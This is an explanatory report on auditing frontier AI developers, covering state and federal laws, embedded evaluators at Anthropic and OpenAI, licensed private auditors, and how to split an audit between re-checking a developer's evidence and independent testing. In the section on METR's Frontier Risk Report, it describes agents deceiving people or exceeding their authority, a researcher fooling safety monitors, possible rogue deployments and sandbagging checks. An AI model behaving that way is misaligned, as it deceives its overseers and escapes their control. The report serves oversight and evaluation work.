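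The auditor might still discover that someone at the company got a score of 20 with a better harness. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published, although the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has a reason to look for results that contradict the published ones. But the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A safety team that had never heard of the better harness could probably rely on that exemption.

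The more a developer promises in its framework, the more demanding the audit becomes. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If it says that an outside evaluator will test every new model before release, the auditor must check that this happened, so the sequential audit enforces a parallel test. A company that says only that it will "consider" outside testing makes a commitment that is much harder to breach. The law may therefore encourage careful developers to write vaguer frameworks.

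Because the audit is annual, it will often come too late to affect a release. If a developer releases a model every two months, the models it released that year will have been available for about five months on average when the audit takes place. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Regulators get some information sooner because the developer must also send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

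If the auditor finds a material deviation, the audit report must describe it and may recommend improvements. The company doesn't have to accept the recommendations or delay a release, but the state's attorney general can go to court. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With the 70% chance of detection from the earlier re-testing example, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only if the false report was worth less than about $2.3 million to it. For a company with revenue above $500 million, most of the deterrence would have to come from the damage to its reputation.

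The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribery, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random.

### California and New York

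Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they use third parties. A developer can meet that requirement by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested its model. Disclosure lets customers and journalists ask why a company avoids outside tests, but it doesn't produce a second opinion.

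States can act against a developer without an audit. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a lawsuit usually follows harm or a public incident, whereas an audit might find the problem before then.

California's two newer laws are about who may audit. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so an IVO could run its own tests as well as examine a developer's controls. But under the law's explicit terms, no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the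 law, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures whether a model can break into a server would probably fall outside this definition. If so, California will regulate sequential checks more closely than parallel ones.

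Some of AB 1405's rules address problems that audits of AI developers already have. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, so a security firm that wrote ten of the hypothetical developer's 40 evaluations couldn't then audit them. The auditor's report must also describe important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which makes it harder to present a narrow check as a complete one. An earlier version of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the legislature weakened that rule before passing the bill, and the final version bars individuals only from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit.

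Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the profession is ready for a register. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called the two bills complementary. A representative of the Transparency Coalition, another supporter, told legislators that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements and that AI needs similar public confidence (Citizen Portal). Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that AI auditing still has no objective standards, so a register would encourage audits of questionable quality (Citizen Portal). Bennett has a point, because the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But an unregulated market already has the same weakness, and without a register there would be no obvious place to report a bad auditor.

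### The White House accord and the federal bill

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The "or" means each company can choose an auditor, who examines its controls, or an evaluator, who tests its models. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. CNBC points out that funding, access and reporting remain unresolved.

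The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a role in federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. OpenAI has told one of them that it supports the IVO provision, and it would rather have a federal requirement for independent technical assessments than separate state requirements. OpenAI endorsed California's two bills on the day the governor signed them, a month after Anthropic backed them.

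A federal law might also replace part of the Illinois law, SB 315. A developer can comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law has equivalent or stricter rules, including independent audits of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. If Congress makes IVOs optional, the federal law probably won't qualify.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Since September 2026 the two companies have gone further than any US law requires by starting to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months and can study its systems and records as well as its finished models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, the tests just before release that some laws rely on would not have caught it either.

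On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Neither pledge settled how much of the evaluators' work would be sequential and how much parallel, and an embedded evaluator can do both.

Anthropic began with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company mentioned the potential conflict of interest in its press release. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it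 financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose business by writing a damaging report.

The METR team that started work in October is much closer to what Amodei promised, because it has access to internal systems and can publish without approval. So by December, Anthropic had kept its pledge for at least one evaluator that it doesn't pay, while SecureBio had less access and less freedom to publish.

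The four agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. The company gives its assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Mother Jones notes that METR had written in October that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

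Zvi credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's earlier pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions its obligations under the White House accord but not the pledge. The accord requires much less, so a company that measures itself against it can claim success with a far smaller programme. But the November agreements are only a first phase, and later ones may come closer to the pledge.

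Neither company appears to have given its evaluators the power to delay a release. The evaluators can publish a disagreement, within the limits of their contracts, and hope that the company, its board or the public will respond. The companies could let the agreements lapse, which they couldn't do with a legally required audit.

### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Under Fathom's model, the government would decide which safety outcomes it wants and license private auditors, called IVOs, to check whether developers achieve them. A developer that opts in would choose an IVO, and certification would partly protect the developer from lawsuits. An IVO that does its job badly could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023, although their private regulators could also impose penalties on developers. Andrew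 Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that IVOs would keep the technical facts separate from political decisions about what to do with them.

Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects IVOs to produce unreliable facts. He compares them to the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks chose and paid the agencies, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could switch to a more compliant agency. An agency that stayed strict would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for being lenient were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. Like IVOs, the agencies had government approval, but that wasn't enough to make them careful.

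Scholl also doubts that customers would punish lenient IVOs. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down, but people who buy an AI product may not be harmed if the model helps a stranger attack a power grid, and might even prefer a developer that spends less on compliance. The threat of losing a licence may also be weak. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

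Freedman answers that having no government oversight would be worse. Evaluators already depend on developers for access and often for income, so they would have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. If evaluators are licensed, the government can at least revoke their licences. Under SB 813, for example, the agency has to develop procedures for suspending an IVO over misleading reports, conflicts of interest or a failure to follow appropriate standards.

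This reply works only if somebody discovers that an IVO's report is wrong before an accident reveals it. A regulator that only reads IVOs' reports is making a sequential check of a sequential check. It would do better to re-test a sample of the models that IVOs have approved, which requires technical staff and a right of access like the one in Article 92. None of the American laws in the table gives a state agency that right.

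Assigning IVOs to developers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition meant to make IVOs improve their methods. But the Gujarat reform suggests that bonuses for accuracy could give randomly assigned auditors another reason to do careful work.

The danger of false confidence also depends on how much legal protection a certificate gives. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the California bill would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong motive to find the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. That makes an unreliable certificate less useful to developers, but it also gives them less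 reason to pay for a rigorous one.

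## How can the two kinds of check be combined in one audit?

An audit of a whole company needs both kinds of check, because outsiders can test some of the developer's claims themselves, while others concern things only the developer has recorded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* allows for both when it describes third-party assessments as confirming safety claims or providing additional evidence for them. The practical problem is how to divide limited time between the two kinds of check.

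### Matching claims to checks

Here are some claims the hypothetical developer might make, and the evidence an evaluator could use to check them:

| Claim | What outsiders can test | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the cyber threshold | Whether it can do their own break-in tasks | Whether it saw similar tasks in training |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Whether they can get past the safeguards | How often real users have done so |
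| Training didn't reward harmless-looking reasoning | Very little | Training data and reward rules |
| The company's internal agents caused three serious incidents | Very little | Agents' records and interviews with staff |
| Monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent | Whether staged misbehaviour sets off an alarm | Which agents the company monitors |
| AI hasn't doubled the speed of the company's research | Very little | Scores of unreleased models |

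Even a claim about capability usually needs some of the developer's evidence. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

The speed of a company's research is at the other extreme. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the speed of its research. They used interviews and internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks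 about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider who tested only released models would have seen the change later and couldn't have worked out how much of it was due to AI.

Even an honest developer's incident count can mislead, because it includes only the incidents somebody noticed. An evaluator can improve on the count by searching the agents' raw records with its own definition of an incident. This is still a sequential check, but the evaluator no longer depends on the developer's judgment.

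*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers a way to break down larger claims by considering whether a model, or an employee misusing one, has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm. It recommends that developers give evidence on all three in case one argument fails. Outsiders can test a model's means directly. Its motives are harder to test because it may behave well only when it recognises a test, so incidents from real use are often better evidence. Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, which an evaluator can attack but can't fully map without the company's help.

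### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Several versions of the model over a remote connection, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
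| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas it didn't sample are like those it did, and that nobody is actively deceiving it | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and records, with authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
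| AAL-4, very high | Almost nothing | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

A higher level involves more sequential checking as well as more parallel testing. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion comes from a parallel check, in which three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Its AAL-2 example comes from sequential checks, in which the auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor also attacks the model more thoroughly than an AAL-1 auditor, but much of the extra assurance comes from seeing the company's records.

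AAL-1 can reveal a dangerous ability that appears under standard testing, but not one that appears only under sophisticated elicitation. AAL-2 can also reveal carelessness and selective reporting. Detecting deliberate concealment mostly requires AAL-3, and even then a very suspicious reader would want more assurance before relying on the audit when the stakes are high. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival countries. It uses several teams with no shared dependencies, which would also reduce the risk that they all miss the same problem.

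In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. METR's team at Anthropic, with its access to internal systems, is probably closest to AAL-2.

The lower cost estimates may not cover tests that need a lot of computing. ARC Prize spent $358,000 on testing GPT-6 Astra, which would use up most of a typical AAL-1 budget and leave little for reviewing documents.

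The levels also address a mistake that more testing of the same model wouldn't fix. An auditor might correctly find that the released model is safe while the company's engineers use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. A related problem is configuration drift, where the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit. Auditors should state exactly which version and settings the audit covers, and the audit should lapse if these change in an important way.

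### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best existing example of combining the two kinds of check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how the companies used those models. METR studied capabilities, alignment and monitoring, which correspond roughly to means, motive and opportunity.

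METR assessed capabilities with four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The companies supplied information about the work their agents did internally. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

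To assess alignment, METR relied more on actual incidents than on benchmarks of models' inclinations or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, to which it gave little weight. The incidents came from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and METR's own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

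The assessment of monitoring shows how the two kinds of evidence can support one conclusion. In the three-week exercise at Anthropic, the METR researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model would have to write down its plans in much the same way, so METR concluded that such a model would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

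That conclusion depends on whether the models need to write down their reasoning. METR tested this by measuring the models' performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, but it also used details of their architecture that only the companies could provide. The companies also stated that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such statements can be wrong without anyone lying, as when Anthropic had to correct its account of a similar kind of training in 2025.

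METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits this warning, although OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time and don't seem to have been trying to gain long-term power.

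METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That is METR's own opinion, but few other assessments have had comparable access to four rival companies. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says that METR also prepared a private report on each company. Buck notes that the public report deliberately makes it very hard to compare the companies. This arrangement probably made the companies more willing to share embarrassing facts, but the public report is little help to someone deciding which company to trust.

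METR can also build on this work in later audits. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR received updated answers to the questionnaire it had used for the Frontier Risk Report. Updating old answers takes less time than starting again, and the evaluator can use the changes to decide what to investigate.

### What internal audit can add

Large companies usually have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of the managers it audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI developer could use one. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but signatories can decide who does the assessment.

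Internal auditors can prepare much of the evidence that outsiders need. At the hypothetical developer, they could make sure the testing software logs every run, including those by product teams. They would then have a good chance of discovering, before any outsider arrived, that the model had solved 20 of the 40 tasks in a better harness. They could also check months later whether the safety team had fixed the problem.

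Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, while decision-making changes more slowly and costs less to audit. But good procedures on paper aren't enough. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but failed to fix known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2017.

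Internal auditors work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider them not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material within the company. This is good for security, but it lets an employee decide what the specialists see.

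For the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team helped METR, an outside reviewer, by giving it an unredacted draft of the team's own review of the report. Such a draft can save outside reviewers time, but they should form their own view first to avoid anchoring on it.

### An audit with 100 evaluator-days

Suppose the hypothetical developer allows 100 evaluator-days before release, for example five people working for 20 business days. The evaluators could divide the time as follows, though the split is illustrative and nobody has tested whether it is the best one.

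| Step | Evaluator-days | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the claim and the rules; developer deposits its results | 8 | Either party changes its criteria or results later |
| Outsiders test the model blind | 45 | The developer's tests were too weak or narrow, or its result would have influenced the outsiders |
| Both disclose their findings | 2 | Someone quietly drops an awkward finding |
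| Both investigate disagreements | 15 | Either party made a mistake in its tests |
| Outsiders review the argument and records | 18 | The conclusion doesn't follow, or the report omits evidence |
| Outsiders re-run a random sample | 7 | Some reported results are wrong or false |
| Outsiders write their report | 5 | Readers overestimate what the audit covered |

The developer begins by giving a sealed copy of its 40 results, its log of test runs and its draft conclusion to a third party, such as a law firm. The evaluators receive a list of what the 40 tasks cover, without the scores, so they can look for gaps. They also record in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. The developer's threshold of 15 out of 40 is 37.5%, so the evaluators might choose 12 out of 30 for their own tasks, if those are about as hard. A model that solves 30% of such tasks on average would solve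 at least 12 by luck in about one run in six, so the evaluators should plan to run the set more than once.

Blind testing takes the most time because elicitation is slow. The evaluators write their tasks, build a harness and keep improving it until further work no longer raises the score. In this example, the final score is 15 of the 30 tasks solved. The evaluators also deposit this result with the law firm, which releases both sets of findings to both parties at the same time.

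The evaluators' 50% is well above the developer's 30%, so the parties run each set of tasks in each harness. As in the earlier example, the model solves 20 of the developer's 40 tasks in the evaluators' harness, which is above the developer's threshold. The developer has little basis for objecting that these tasks were too easy, because it wrote them.

If both findings had been that the model was below the threshold, the evaluators could have spent most of these 15 days on more elicitation, in case both harnesses were weak.

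The evaluators then examine the developer's argument and records. They do this late so that the argument can't influence their tests and so that they can use the disagreement to decide what to ask. They would ask everyone who had worked with the model, including product engineers, whether they had tried other harnesses. They might then find the unreported score of 20, even if it was missing from the log.

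Finally, they choose ten results at random and re-run them. This would probably expose a developer that had falsified several results, but it could easily miss a single false one. So they should also re-run any result the conclusion depends on.

### The same 100 days spent on one kind of check

In a purely sequential audit, the evaluators could read every transcript, re-run all 40 evaluations and interview many more employees. They would probably find any false scores. But they would reproduce the score of 12 and would learn about the better harness only if they happened to interview the right engineer.

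In a purely parallel audit, the evaluators could spend about twice as long on blind testing. They would very likely find that the model was above the threshold, and they might also find dangers that the combined audit missed. But they couldn't explain why the developer got a different answer, or say whether its other claims were reliable.

A simple model shows when it is worth combining the two kinds of check. Suppose new tests are the only way to find some problems, and examining the developer's evidence is the only way to find the rest. Suppose also that 100 days of either kind of check would find 80% of the problems that kind can find, and that each undiscovered problem has the same chance of being found on any day. Fifty days would then find 55% of those problems, because the share left undiscovered would be √0.2, or about 45%. In the table, the combined audit spends half its time on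 each kind of check.

| Share of problems that only new tests can find | Sequential audit finds | Parallel audit finds | Combined audit finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 16% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| 80% | 16% | 64% | 55% |

The combined audit finds the most problems if this share is between about 31% and 69%. Outside that range, a specialised audit does better, but only if the developer and evaluators guessed the right kind. The combined audit also finds the same proportion of problems whatever the share is, which is useful when nobody knows where the problems are.

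The advantage comes from diminishing returns. If the second 50 days of testing found as many problems as the first 50, the combined audit would find only 40% and would never beat the better of the two specialised audits. This assumption of diminishing returns seems reasonable, since evaluators usually find the easiest problems first.

But the model leaves out start-up time. Suppose the evaluators need 20 days to build a harness and another 20 to learn the company's records. A combined audit then has 60 productive days left, while a specialised one has 80. If those 80 days still find 80% of the problems that one kind of check can find, the combined audit finds only about 45% of all problems. It then finds more than a specialised audit only when between 43% and 57% of the problems need new tests. An evaluator with just a few days should therefore probably choose one kind of check and do it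 properly. With 100 days, combining them is sensible unless the developer's main claim clearly calls for one kind.

### When the parties still disagree

The parties should settle the rules for disagreements before testing starts, because afterwards each will know which rule favours it. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings at set points. The auditor should record its objections and include them in the report where appropriate. If the parties still can't agree, they should take the dispute to arbitration.

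Arbitration can determine who is right, but the hypothetical developer also needs to know whether it may release the model in the meantime. A reasonable rule would be to treat the model as above the threshold if the evaluators can show a break-in that someone else can reproduce. The developer would then have to prove that the break-in was an artefact, for instance because the harness had leaked the answer. The heavier burden on the developer is fair because a successful break-in is stronger evidence than a failed attempt.

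A developer that treats the model as above the threshold could still release it, either with the safeguards that its own rules require for a more dangerous model or only to customers it has vetted. A false alarm would then do less harm, so it is easier to justify letting one party's warning take effect. If the safeguards aren't ready, the release has to wait.

A third evaluator, whom both parties chose in advance, could arbitrate disputes about scores by re-running the contested tasks within, say, ten business days. Running more tests won't settle a dispute about what a score means. If both parties agree that the model can take control of a practice server but disagree about whether this would help a real attacker, they need someone with experience of real attacks. The board could still overrule the arbitrator, but it should have to explain why in writing and let the evaluators say publicly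 that it did so.

Auditors need a different rule when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw adverse inferences if the company lacks adequate justification, with arbitration available if it thinks this is unfair. If the hypothetical developer won't show its log of test runs, the evaluators could report that they found no support for the claim that it reported every test, but they shouldn't say that it hid something. They can still give their best estimate of the danger separately, so that readers don't confuse a penalty for secrecy with evidence that the model is dangerous.

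### Delay, security and scarce evaluators

Developers will object that 20 business days is too long. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so the audit would take up about a quarter of that time. A developer in a close race might lose customers, and a delay can also hold back safety improvements in the new model.

But much of the work doesn't need the final model. The evaluators can agree on the rules, write their tasks and build a harness during training, and they can examine decision-making once a year. They can also start testing an earlier version, as long as they repeat the most important tests on the released version. This would shorten the delay but not remove it, because a dangerous ability may appear only in the final version.

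Companies also worry about security. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and every additional person with access is another possible source of a leak.

The combined audit reduces this risk because most of the evaluators never need to see secrets. The people who test the model blind need access to the model and to a suitable version without safeguards, as well as enough computing power. One or two others can read sensitive records on the company's premises, using its equipment. But their colleagues can't easily check their conclusions, so the company should let at least two people see any record that matters.

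Evaluators also need to keep their tasks secret, because a developer that sees them can train a model to do well on them. The developer should therefore promise not to keep the tasks or use them in training. Special hardware might eventually let evaluators run a test without seeing the model or revealing their tasks to the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system with OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

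The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that dedicated safety evaluation organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on leading AI systems.

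Still, the number of people needed for audits like this one isn't impossibly large. If five developers each release a major model every 110 days, there are about 17 releases a year. If auditing one kind of risk takes 100 evaluator-days per release, and each evaluator works 220 days a year, that would require fewer than eight full-time evaluators. Covering four kinds would require about 30. Finding 30 people with the right skills would be difficult, and they would have to be available whenever a developer was ready. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, since many already have the technical skills.

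Until there are enough evaluators, developers and evaluators will have to choose which models get the full 100 days. If they base this choice on the developer's own scores, a model whose dangers the developer missed will get the least scrutiny. They could instead prioritize models trained with much more computing power or given new tools, and choose some of the others at random.
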